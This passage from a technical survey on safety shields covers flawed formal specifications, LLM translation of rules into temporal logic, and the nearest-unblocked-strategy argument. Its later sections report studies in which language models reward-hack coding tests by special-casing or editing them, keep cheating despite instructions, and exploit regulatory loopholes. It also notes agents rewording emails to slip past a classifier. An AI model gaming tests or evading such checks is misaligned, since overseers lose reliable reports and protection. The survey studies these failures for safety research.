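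The first term covers errors in the latent model: $\gamma$ is the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent, $L$ is the steepest slope of $\phi$, and $\alpha$ is the constant in the barrier condition. The second term covers information the encoder drops. The designers choose one reference state for each latent, and $\bar{D}$ is the largest amount by which the real margin of another reachable state with the same latent can fall below the reference state's margin.

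The theorem assumes that $\phi$ never overstates the margin of the reference state and that $\bar{D}$ is finite. $\bar{D}$ is finite if differences in the hidden part of the state shrink over time, outside influences on that part stay bounded, and the safety margin does not change too steeply with it. Because the lower limit on $h$ is negative, designers also have to add both terms to the filter's threshold and check that the barrier condition still holds at the new threshold.

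Mootz and colleagues estimated these terms for 60 learned encoders, half of them trained to preserve the cart's position. The estimated bound left a region that the filter could treat as safe for 29 of those 30, but for none of the 29 other encoders they evaluated. Low model error did not predict this result, since the error was higher on average for the encoders that preserved the position. The bounds are estimated from samples, so they are not certificates, and training the encoders used the full physical state, which a camera does not provide.

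*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests filters that use images. A ball moves through a maze with a block that is visible to the camera but missing from the planner's encoding of the image. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter that used this encoding made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. It accepted 1.8 per cent of all dangerous actions, close to its target of 2 per cent, but 15.3 per cent of those that were dangerous because of the block.

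A separate encoder, trained only to predict safety, reduced the second figure to 2.9 per cent. It also reduced the share of safe actions that the filter refused from 30.2 to 16.1 per cent. Such an encoder can recover what the planner's encoder dropped, but not what the camera failed to record. The statistical guarantee requires the encoder to stay fixed after calibration and the calibration data to represent the dangers met in use. It also assumes that the backup manoeuvre, here braking, keeps the system safe whenever the filter refuses an action.

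### Filters that rely on inferred intentions

No sensor directly measures what another person intends to do. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a filter for a vehicle that meets someone crossing the road. The person might be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and each type has its own range of possible velocities. The vehicle updates the probability of each type as it observes the person, and the filter ignores any type whose probability falls below a threshold. A belief support would keep that type as long as its probability was above zero.

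Ignoring unlikely types makes the filter less cautious, but its guarantee then depends on what Hu calls the Inference Hypothesis, which requires the person's actual movement at every moment to be possible for at least one type the filter still includes. The guarantee also requires solving the safety game exactly, but Hu approximates the solution with a neural network.

The vehicle stayed safe in 94.3 per cent of 1,000 simulated encounters with an opponent trained to cause failures, compared with 77.7 per cent with a filter that did not use the inferred probabilities. Inference can therefore help considerably, but the opponent also learned to move in ways that kept the vehicle uncertain about the opponent's type.

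In a larger test of 20,000 runs, with a slightly stricter filter, the inference failed in 475, and 338 of those (71 per cent) were unsafe. Of the other 19,525 runs, 100 (0.5 per cent) were unsafe. Errors in the neural network probably caused those 100, since an exact filter would be safe whenever the hypothesis holds.

Hu therefore trains a classifier to predict at the start of an encounter whether the inference will be reliable. If it predicts that the inference will be unreliable, the vehicle hands over control or uses a more cautious filter. Among 20,000 runs that the classifier accepted, 107 were unsafe, and the inference had failed in 101 of these.

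## Incomplete and mistaken safety specifications

A shield can have a sound abstraction, correct bounds and accurate sensors and still enforce the wrong rules. The hot-water tank's specification covers only the water level and the timing of the valve. Suppose the agent also controls the heater and is still rewarded for saving energy. It can save energy by keeping the water cooler, and no rule sets a minimum temperature. Water at 40 °C is warm enough for a shower, but Legionella bacteria, which can cause a severe form of pneumonia, multiply at roughly 20 to 45 °C. Operators therefore usually store hot water at 60 °C or above. The theorem would still hold if the shielded agent kept the tank at 40 °C for years, because doing so doesn't violate the specification.

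### Kinds of error

As with the missing temperature limit, the specification in one of the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues omits a hazard. In the video game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine that picks up divers. The specification requires the submarine to surface before its oxygen runs out and forbids it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The game also contains objects that the submarine has to avoid or destroy, but neither rule mentions them, so a shielded submarine can crash into one without violating the specification.

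Suppose the tank's designers now add the rule $\mathbf{G}(\text{temp} \geq 60)$. This can still go wrong in several ways.

The rule may constrain a proxy instead of the real hazard. Hot water rises, so a thermometer near the top of the tank can correctly show 60 °C while the water at the bottom is at 40 °C. The fault is in the rule, which covers the temperature in only one place, although bacteria can grow anywhere in the tank.

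The threshold may be wrong. A designer thinking of comfort instead of hygiene might enter 40, and the rule would then permit temperatures it should exclude.

The temporal operator may be wrong or missing. Without the $\mathbf{G}$, the formula $\text{temp} \geq 60$ constrains only the first moment of the run. With $\mathbf{F}$ ("eventually") in its place, the water only has to be hot at some point. That is a liveness property, which the shield's theorem doesn't cover.

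A rule may also be right in one context and wrong in another. Water at 60 °C can scald skin within seconds, so the new rule suits a tank whose taps mix in cold water, but not one that feeds a washbasin directly. Alshiekh and colleagues mention "always driving in the correct lane" as a requirement for a self-driving car. A shield that enforced this literally would never let the car pass a broken-down lorry blocking its lane.

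Finally, rules can conflict in ways that their wording doesn't reveal. Keeping the tank from running dry is easy, and so is keeping the water above 60 °C if no cold water has to come in. But the abstraction allows an outflow of 1 litre a second to continue forever, so on average 1 litre of cold water has to replace it each second. If that water arrives at 10 °C, heating it to 60 °C takes about 209 kilowatts. A household immersion heater delivers about 3 kilowatts, so no strategy can satisfy both rules with one.

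### Why the shield enforces a mistaken rule

The algorithm that computes the shield receives the specification as an automaton, without the reasons behind it. The proof holds whether or not that automaton expresses a sensible requirement. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) points out that there are no safeguards for a user who misunderstands a formula, because the tool will "blindly apply this property".

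Because the shield interferes as little as possible, it allows whatever the specification does not forbid. A mistaken rule can also make the shield override a sensible agent. If a designer types $\leq$ instead of $\geq$ in the temperature rule, the shield will switch off the heater whenever an agent tries to keep the water at 65 °C. People tend to notice mistakes of this kind because the water is lukewarm or the car won't move, but a rule that is too weak causes no noticeable problem until the harm occurs. Testing doesn't help much if the testers count violations of the same formula, since a working shield will always prevent them.

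### How well people read and write formulas

Greenman and colleagues studied how well people understand LTL in four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students in a logic course wrote and answered questions for one another. The team then put the questions that had exposed the most misunderstandings to 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who already knew LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The formulas were short and described simple things, such as a panel with three coloured lights.

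| Participants | Wrong when writing LTL from English | Wrong when putting LTL into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

These rates probably overstate how often people get an ordinary rule wrong, because the questions were chosen for their difficulty. But real specifications are much longer, which leaves more room for mistakes, and the error rate was higher for writing formulas, which a shield's designers have to do.

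The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always", as in the temperature rule without its $\mathbf{G}$. In every round, every question received at least one answer with this mistake. In reading, the difficulty was with "until". The formula $x\,\mathbf{U}\,y$ requires $x$ to hold until $y$ does, and it also requires $y$ to happen eventually. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 overlooked the second requirement. "The valve stays closed until an inspector approves it" is a safety specification only if it allows the approval never to happen. The strict LTL meaning also requires the approval to happen, which no shield can bring about.

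Some wrong answers came from ambiguous English wording. Where the question said that a blue light "will turn on", Greenman and colleagues meant that it would be on now or later, but some students described a change from off to on. The researchers classed these answers as reasonable.

Designers could have experts write the specification and ask other people to review it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people review specifications in signal temporal logic, which extends LTL to measured quantities and time intervals. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game for blue. If not, they had to say whether no such plan existed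 or whether some of the plans could lose.

On average the participants were right in 45 per cent of cases, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. The participants leaned towards approval, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A reviewer who checks a shield's specification this way would find some of the safe behaviour it permits but miss the dangerous behaviour.

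Participants familiar with formal methods scored higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Presenting the specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main problem. Most participants came from the general public and were new to the task, so engineers who review specifications every day may do better. But there was little earlier evidence for the common claim that people can easily interpret such formulas. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than its own authors.

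### Language models as translators

Language models can now write the formulas, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how well they do it. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, 2026) generated random formulas, turned them into English with fixed rules and had language models rephrase the sentences. Newcomb and Ochoa (*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, 2026) took 15 requirements from real software documents, asked six models to translate each one five times and judged all 450 formulas by hand. Schön, Banse and colleagues (*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, 2026) used three sets of sentences to test a small translator that can run on a robot, with two large models for comparison.

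| Study | Sentences | Models | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat and colleagues | 5,900, from random formulas | Claude Opus 4.7 / GPT-5.5 | 69.0% / 66.8% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 real requirements | six models | 63% to 83% at the first attempt |
| Schön and colleagues | 678 robot instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 / GPT-6 Astra | 91.0% / 88.5% |
| Schön and colleagues | 1,992, many with nested operators | Claude Opus 5.5 / GPT-6 Astra | 74.0% / 73.3% |
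| Schön and colleagues | 599 commands for a mine rover | Claude Opus 5.5 / GPT-6 Astra | 97.2% / 96.2% |

Translation accuracy depends more here on the kind of sentence than on which of the two leading models is used. The rover's commands combine at most three rules from eleven known families, whereas the random formulas can be very long, and Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy falls as formulas become more complex. Designers who build their specification from short standard patterns can therefore expect better results. Even so, if a model translates each rule correctly with a probability of 97.2 per cent, and the errors are independent, a specification with 20 rules has a 43 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake.

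As with the students, part of the problem is the English. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the rephrased sentences that no model had translated correctly. They rewrote 29.3 per cent of all the rephrased sentences, which raised the average success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points. The review couldn't have lowered the scores, because every model had already failed on the sentences it covered. Still, many of those sentences evidently didn't express the formula well enough for anyone to recover it.

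About a quarter of the formulas in Newcomb and Ochoa's study were wrong, and some of the errors are of the kind that a shield would turn into permission. One requirement allows operators to override an automatic mode manually, except under two special conditions. A typical wrong translation was

$$\mathbf{G}\big((a \wedge \neg e \wedge \neg h) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}p\big),$$

where $a$ means that the automatic mode is on, $e$ and $h$ are the special conditions, and $p$ means that a manual override is permitted. If $e$ or $h$ is true, the left side is false and the implication holds whatever $p$ is. The formula therefore grants the permission in normal conditions but never withdraws it in special ones, for which it would need a second part such as $\mathbf{G}((e \vee h) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\neg p)$. The models translated this requirement correctly in only 17 per cent of attempts, although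 it is short and looks simple.

Newcomb and Ochoa counted 32 formulas that left out part of the requirement and 23 that could be true while the requirement was violated, but only two with incorrect syntax. The benefit of methods that guarantee a well-formed formula is therefore limited. Schön and colleagues' small translator provides this guarantee by assembling the formula from answers to multiple-choice questions. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricts small models to valid grammar, and it captured meaning best when it also gave them similar examples to follow.

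A formula also has to use the facts that the shield receives. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports a severe drop in accuracy when the symbols in a formula must refer to things in a concrete world. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024, translated only about 15 per cent of requirements correctly, even with examples. They often failed because they used names that the context did not define. Newer models do much better on the robot instructions in the table, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

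### What the available checks can catch

Designers can have the formula translated back into English and compare the result with what they meant. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed grammatical rules, so that the English follows the formula exactly, and compute a controller only after the user has confirmed the sentence. Since people made fewer errors reading LTL than writing it, checking the translation should catch some mistakes. But participants in Siu and colleagues' study had an English version in some cases, and it didn't help them see what a specification permitted.

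A realisability check determines whether any strategy can satisfy the specification in the modelled environment. Computing the winning region answers this, so the check needs no extra work. For the tank with the small heater, the region would be empty, and the designers would learn that their rules conflict. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the practical solution is then to lower the safety requirements, if possible. The designers could also make the guarantee conditional, for example on a limited demand for hot water. But the check can't detect a missing rule, because removing rules only makes a specification easier to satisfy, and one with no rules is always realisable.

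A vacuity check looks for parts of a specification that have no effect. For a shield, one can delete a rule, repeat the computation and compare the allowed actions. If the temperature rule is missing its $\mathbf{G}$ and the tank starts hot, deleting the rule changes nothing, so the check exposes the mistake. It also catches a rule that begins "if the water is above 110 °C" when the tank is open to the air and the water can't get that hot. A rule with the wrong threshold usually passes the check because it still affects which actions are allowed.

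Example traces show what a formula means in particular cases. Designers can collect traces that should be allowed and traces that should be forbidden, then check whether the formula classifies them correctly. A tool can also generate traces that the formula permits and show them to people who know the system. Siu and colleagues recommend presenting examples alongside the specification. They reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data and found that participants in that study judged single traces more accurately than their own participants judged whole specifications. However, the participants judging traces had only two possible answers, while those judging specifications had three.

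The examples have to include facts that the specification leaves out. A run of the tank that lists only water levels and valve settings looks harmless whatever the temperature. If the simulator also tracks temperature, a plumber may notice that the water stays at 40 °C for a week.

Mutation testing measures how well the examples test the specification. A program makes small changes to the specification, such as altering a threshold or removing an operator, and checks whether any example distinguishes the changed version from the original. If $\text{level} < 100$ becomes $\text{level} < 101$, the shield lets the valve open at up to 94 litres instead of 93. Only a run in which the level reaches exactly 100 litres reveals the difference, so a set of examples without such a run doesn't test that boundary. Because the changes start from the existing rules, which are about the valve, mutation testing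 doesn't reveal that a rule about something else, such as bacteria, is missing.

Hazard analysis starts from the possible harm instead of the formula. Engineers, operators and others who know the system list what could go wrong, such as flooding, scalding or infection, and work back to the conditions that would cause it. Of these checks, it is the most likely to add a new variable to the specification. It depends on the participants' knowledge and imagination, and they cannot tell when the list is complete.

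None of these checks can prove that a specification is complete. Let $H$ be the set of all harmful traces and $L(\varphi)$ the set of traces that the specification $\varphi$ permits. Completeness means that

$$L(\varphi) \cap H = \varnothing.$$

Proving this requires a formal description of $H$. Anyone who had a correct description could use it as the specification, and if the description is incomplete, the proof has the same gap. The formal checks therefore compare the specification with itself, with the model or with a finite set of examples, and never with everything that people would regard as harm.

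The choice of labels also limits what a specification can distinguish. Two runs of a tank, one at 40 °C and one at 60 °C, can have the same sequence of levels and valve settings. If the shield reads nothing else, every formula permits both runs or forbids both, and a more expressive logic can't separate them without a temperature reading.

### Rules for language-model agents

Developers can apply the same idea to language-model agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as sending emails or running commands. An enforcement program intercepts each action and blocks it if it breaks a rule. A company might require that no email with customer data leaves the company without approval:

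$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{send} \wedge \text{external} \wedge \text{customer data}) \rightarrow \text{approved}\big).$$

One can prove that the program never lets through an email that violates this formula, provided that the four labels are correct. Ordinary code can determine three of them from the type of action, the recipient's address and a log of approvals. The fourth, whether a text contains customer data, requires judgement, so the program has to rely on a language model or another classifier. Könighofer and colleagues likewise point out that a shield can keep a vehicle out of every state labelled "collision" but can't ensure that the vision system classifies an object correctly.

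The guarantee for the whole system is then only as good as the classifier. If the classifier misses 2 per cent of the emails that contain customer data, and the agent tries to send 1,000 such emails without approval, about 20 will get out even though the enforcement program makes no error. The miss rate may be higher in practice than in tests, particularly if the agent keeps rewording rejected emails until they get through.

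Developers can avoid the judgement by choosing a label that code can compute, for instance by requiring approval for every external email. The proof then covers the rule completely, but the rule is a proxy for the real concern and delays many harmless messages. Other exact proxies are too weak, such as a filter for sixteen-digit card numbers, which would miss a customer's medical history.

Safety rules often start as a policy document in prose. If a language model translates the document into formulas, it can introduce errors that proving the enforcement code correct doesn't remove. Suppose a model writes a function that checks each action, together with a contract that defines what the function must return, and a verification tool proves that the code fulfils the contract. The proof rules out programming errors, but the contract is also a formal specification and may be wrong. For example,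 one of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements lets only the user who started a call talk, while all others may only listen. The models often formalised only one half of this requirement. Code proven correct against a contract with the same omission would enforce only that half.

A rule about a single email needs no model of the environment, because blocking the action is enough to prevent a violation. A model becomes necessary for a rule such as "delete every temporary copy of customer data within ten steps". If the storage service rejects the deletion, the enforcement program can't satisfy the rule by blocking anything. It would have had to stop the agent from making the copy, and to determine that in advance, it would need a model of how the storage service can respond.

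## Optimising agents against a fixed specification

A gap in a specification causes harm only if the agent does something that the missing rule would have forbidden. An agent that acts at random may rarely do so, but a reinforcement-learning agent searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. If the gap permits that behaviour, the agent will tend to find it.

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, early AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that when designers forbid the plan an optimiser rates highest, it takes the best remaining plan, which may be nearly the same. He imagines an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. When it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin, it plans to do so, and the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, then to a new drug the penalty doesn't cover, then to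 paying people to administer heroin. The programmers extend the penalty each time, but only to what they have seen or thought of, and each gain in the system's abilities opens up new options.

The hot-water tank can show the same pattern. Suppose the agent sets the thermostat in whole degrees from 40 to 65 °C and earns reward for saving energy. It chooses 40 °C, where Legionella bacteria can grow. If the designers forbid that setting, the agent chooses 41 °C, which is hardly any safer. They would have to forbid 20 settings before it chose 60 °C.

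### The argument as a maximum

Let $\Pi$ be the set of all plans, $F$ the plans that the specification forbids, and $U(\pi)$ the reward that the agent expects from plan $\pi$. A perfect optimiser chooses

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi \setminus F} U(\pi).$$

Let $H$ be the set of harmful plans. Leaving ties aside, the agent chooses a harmful plan exactly when

$$\max_{\pi \in H \setminus F} U(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi \setminus (F \cup H)} U(\pi).$$

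This requires a gap, where at least one harmful plan is outside $F$. The highest-reward harmful plan in the gap must also have a higher reward than any harmless plan. Finally, the agent must be able to find that harmful plan, since a real agent compares only the plans it comes across.

Arbital adds that the domain must be too rich for designers to check every alternative. In noughts and crosses, someone who forbids playing in the centre can confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess is too large for such a check, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches because its designers can define winning exactly. Designers usually have neither a complete list of real-world harms nor an exact definition of harm. Arbital also gives the example of law, where banning a profitable scheme often leads to a similar scheme that barely complies.

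Replacing the ban with a penalty does not close the gap. The agent then maximises $U(\pi) - \lambda P(\pi)$, where $P$ measures the behaviour that the designers want to discourage and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. $P(\pi)$ is zero in the gap, so increasing $\lambda$ has no effect there.

### Why the size of a gap is a poor measure of exposure

Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans, and the 100 with the highest reward are harmful. The specification blocks 99 of these, leaving 901 plans, one of which is harmful. An agent that chose at random would pick a harmful plan 0.11 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent without the specification. An optimiser picks a harmful plan every time, with or without the specification, because the one left unblocked has a higher reward than any of the 900 harmless plans.

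Most real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. If an agent draws $k$ different plans at random and takes the best, it picks the harmful one whenever the sample contains it, which happens with probability $k/901$.

| How the agent chooses from the 901 plans | Chance of the harmful plan |
|---|---|
| One at random | 0.11% |
| The best of 10 drawn at random | 1.1% |
| The best of 100 drawn at random | 11.1% |
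| The best of all | 100% |

A large gap can also cause no harm. If the specification blocks only 50 of the harmful plans, but the other 50 all have lower rewards than the best harmless plan, then 5.3 per cent of the allowed plans are harmful and a perfect optimiser never picks one.

Random testing can therefore overstate or understate the risk with a trained agent. Random tests like those of Brorholt and colleagues are stricter than testing with the trained agent if reward leads the agent away from the gap. But if a violation requires one particular sequence of ten actions, with four options at each step, there is a 39 per cent chance that a million random attempts would all miss it, while an agent that earns reward at each step along the way could learn it quickly.

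*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which gaps a learning agent exploits, using a small language model trained on maths problems with another language model as the grader. It covers 14 families of worthless answers, such as empty symbols or gibberish, that a grader may wrongly accept. In five of the 12 main runs, the model ended up exploiting a family that was neither the one the grader accepted most often nor the one the model tried most often. Predicting which family the model would exploit required both how often the grader accepted each one and how often the model tried it. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick gave the model about 2.6 times as much advantage in training as on easy ones. This fits the requirement that the harmful plan must earn more reward than honest work.

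### Forbidding outcomes instead of actions

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against a list of forbidden behaviours. A shield instead forbids an outcome, along with every modelled route to it. If the shield's abstraction is sound, no plan it allows can cause that outcome, however much reward the outcome would bring and however thoroughly the agent searches.

Suppose the tank's agent earned reward for a high water level. If it caused a flood by opening the valve at 98 litres, its designers might forbid opening the valve at 94 litres or above. The agent could still open it at 93 litres and leave it open, and the tank would overflow after four seconds of full inflow. The shield prevents this too, because it forces an open valve to close once the level is above 97 litres.

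The argument therefore fails when the specification names the outcome and the model is sound, but it still applies to harms missing from the specification and routes missing from the model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar distinction between flaws in the reward and environments with too few constraints, where agents exploit glitches or omissions. The first usually calls for changing what the agent is rewarded for, and the second for changing the environment, although the boundary is fuzzy.

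An unmodelled route to a violation is dangerous mainly when taking it increases the agent's reward. Suppose the model omits a circulation pump that the agent can run to return half a litre a second from the pipes to the tank. An agent rewarded for keeping the level high would learn to run the pump when the tank is nearly full and the shield keeps the valve closed, and the tank would overflow. The model also omits a slow leak, but the leak lowers the level, so the agent has no incentive to exploit it.

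Arbital concludes that AI systems should choose from strategies that people have approved, instead of from everything except a list of bad ones. For the tank, this could mean allowing only thermostat settings from 60 to 65 °C and a few tested valve schedules. The agent would lose some chances to save energy, and the designers would still have to make sure the approved set contains nothing harmful.

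In the discussion below the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano largely agrees with the argument but doubts that anyone will build the systems it criticises. He considers maximising something and ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties "totally doomed", so he expects reasonable people to work on other designs. Yudkowsky suspects that they really disagree about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich set of options. Christiano's reply offers little reassurance about shields, because a reward-maximising agent behind a shield has much the same structure as the designs he rejects. That structure is easier to defend for a water tank, where engineers can list the serious harms and most of the ways to cause them, than for an agent with internet access.

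### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong suggests a different solution in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. His example is a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, then a red one, and so on. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat such prohibitions, or patches, as examples and infer the general rule not to break vases. He hopes that an AI system given more varied patches, such as "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings", could infer very different restrictions, such as not imprisoning small children.

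Armstrong leaves open whether any set of examples would be rich enough for this, and whether the system might learn to manipulate the people who supply the patches. Arbital gives a reason to doubt that examples would be enough. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape that a few labelled examples would not determine. Armstrong later commented on his post that he no longer really agreed with it.

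One commenter was more hopeful, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, and "no vases" is simpler than a list of colours. A system that is unsure where a rule ends might also avoid anything close to a forbidden action, instead of taking the nearest unblocked strategy. Another commenter objected that the simplest rule can be the wrong one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its reward is the button press, not what the people wanted.

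A learned rule is also subject to the selection effect. If it recognises 99 of the 100 harmful plans in the earlier example, the optimiser picks the one it misses, just as it did with the hand-written specification. Learning helps if it removes the mistakes that the optimiser can exploit for higher reward, but high average accuracy does not establish that it has. A shield could enforce a learned rule, but its proof would guarantee only compliance with the rule as learned.

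### Telling models not to exploit a flaw

Researchers have tested versions of the argument on language models that write code. Automatic tests check the code, and a model can pass them without doing the task properly. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written task, so any model that passes must have cheated. When the instructions only forbade modifying the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85 per cent of one set of short problems. When a stricter prompt also told them to stop and report flawed tests, and not to tailor their code to the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 1 per cent of the problems and o3 on 33 per cent.

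In this experiment the models could submit code but had no tools for editing files, so the narrow ban named a method that was already largely unavailable. The high rates show that forbidding one method leaves the others open, but not that the ban made the models switch methods. A strict prompt helped much less on tasks from larger software projects, where GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of tasks with the strict prompt and 66 per cent with a looser one. Making the tests read-only was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them, but it did not stop methods such as special-casing, where the code returns the expected answer for the exact input in a test.

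Instructions had even less effect in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI models, asked o3 not to cheat on one of its tasks, or to solve it in the intended way, and ran each wording 20 times. Most runs still involved reward hacking. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, 14 of 20 runs did. METR also warns that training a model against the cheating that monitors detect may make its cheating harder to detect.

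A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, responded very differently in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026). Given altered versions of 60 short problems, it cheated on 22, always by special-casing. After Ghosh added the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass", it cheated on one. It did not cheat on any task it had previously handled honestly, and it solved 28 of 30 unaltered problems, compared with 29 before. It could have edited the test file instead, but it did not.

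This is good evidence against automatic substitution, although it comes from one model and one kind of problem. The model also cheated less, on six to eight tasks, when told that someone would review its work or just that the session was recorded. This suggests that the added sentences did more than remove one option. An instruction can change what a model is trying to do, whereas Yudkowsky assumes that the agent's objective stays the same.

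An instruction may not prevent an exploit that training keeps rewarding. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, with prompts that ranged from requesting reward hacking to prohibiting it. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. The behaviour a model learns can also depend on keeping the prompt it was trained with. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models trained with an extra sentence about passing the test exploited a loophole almost every time, but they almost stopped when the researchers removed the sentence after training.

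### Patching rules and closing exploits

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment closest to Yudkowsky's story. They built 72 simulated environments with written rules, 32 of them based on real regulations from which they had removed later amendments. A language model proposed strategies, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that scored well. Each time the model exploited a loophole, the researchers' system added a rule against it, and strategies that broke any current rule earned no reward. Without being told to look for loopholes, the model found strategies that matched 61 per cent of the real amendments on average.

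Liu and colleagues continued for 100 rounds in five environments and found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each. Later strategies often kept the same mechanism but adapted to the wording of the new rules. Liu and colleagues explain that many rules addressed the visible form of an exploit and left its mechanism intact, which is the weakness of a list of forbidden actions. The patches still had some effect. The best scores came early in four of the five environments, and in four of the five no strategy in the last round complied with all the rules. A language model simulated the consequences and judged the matches, so these figures measure loopholes in a simplified world.

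Multiplying the existing penalties by up to 20 delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many of the real amendments the model rediscovered. This fits the formula with $\lambda$, since a strategy that avoids every penalised outcome incurs no penalty at any weight.

Designers can also close the exploits. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a combination of protective measures reduced the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without a noticeable loss of task success. The most effective single measure reduced the rate by 41.5 per cent, and restricting access to files reduced it by 36.9 per cent, so the models often did not switch to another exploit when one was closed. Still, it took several measures to prevent most of the exploitation.

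The exploits that remain after an environment is hardened may be rare but still succeed often. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that several known shortcuts, such as tampering with tests, were no longer associated with success after hardening. Agents retrieved an existing solution in only 4.32 per cent of runs, but 72.34 per cent of those runs succeeded, well above the average. Some of these tasks may have been easier, but if the shortcut itself caused the success, further training would tend to make it more common. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every model tested still attempted reward hacking in a hardened environment, and on many different problems.

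Designers can use an optimiser to look for such gaps before deployment. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) argues that a single round of patching is not enough. In its method, one AI agent, which can read the scoring program's code, repeatedly attacks the program while another repairs it. This tests a specification much more thoroughly than random behaviour does, but gaps may remain even if the attacker finds none.

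### Limiting the search and offering alternatives

Another reply to Yudkowsky's argument is to make the agent optimise less. In the example with 901 plans, the agent could choose at random from the best tenth instead of always taking the best plan. It would then pick the harmful plan about 1.1 per cent of the time. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the allowed plans is harmful and the agent chooses at random from the best share $q$, the chance that it picks a harmful plan is at most $\varepsilon/q$.

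This works only with a good specification. Without one, the best 100 of the 1,000 plans are all harmful, so choosing from the best tenth would still cause harm every time. The agent also gives up some reward, and the risk adds up over repeated decisions, as it does under a shield that limits only the risk of each action.

Limits on training had little effect in three of Liu and colleagues' environments. Without limits, the model rediscovered 70 per cent of the real amendments on average. Making its answers much less varied lowered this to 57 per cent, while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour left the figure between 67 and 73 per cent. Both methods restrict how the model searches, but exploiting the loopholes still earns the most reward.

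Designers can instead give the agent a harmless option that it prefers to the exploit. Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by reporting that it needed human attention. On the larger software tasks with contradictory tests, this option reduced cheating from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

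## Detecting at runtime that the environment has left the verified model

A shield's model can become wrong while the shield is in use, such as when a seal wears out or an agent discovers a pump that the model omits. Sensor readings may reveal the error, although the proof cannot. A model monitor is a program that runs alongside the shield and checks whether observed transitions are consistent with the model used in the proof.

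The hot-water tank's shield already has most of what such a monitor needs. Its abstraction automaton detects when the readings contradict the model. The shield then allows every action, but designers could have it raise an alarm instead.

This alarm can come too late. Suppose again that the valve opens at 93 litres and 2.5 litres flow in each second. After one second the gauge, which reports whole litres, shows 95, which the model allows. After another second it shows 98, a jump of three litres that contradicts the model. But by then no action can satisfy all the rules, because the valve has to stay open for one more second.

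### Testing whether the model can explain a transition

Monitors for continuous systems have to come from the equations of motion, because there is no finite automaton to check against. ModelPlex, a method implemented in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, derives a monitor from a verified model. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extend it to imperfect sensors and actuators and explain why monitoring the safety rule itself is not enough. Software that breaks a rule can often stop before it does any damage, but once a car is too close to brake in time, detecting the violation can't prevent the crash. ModelPlex therefore tests whether the system still behaves like the model, because the safety proof covers everything the model can do next.

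Let $x$ be the previous measured state and $x^+$ the current one. Let $\alpha$ stand for one control decision and the motion that follows it. In slightly simplified notation, the monitor's condition is

$$\langle \alpha \rangle\,(x = x^+),$$

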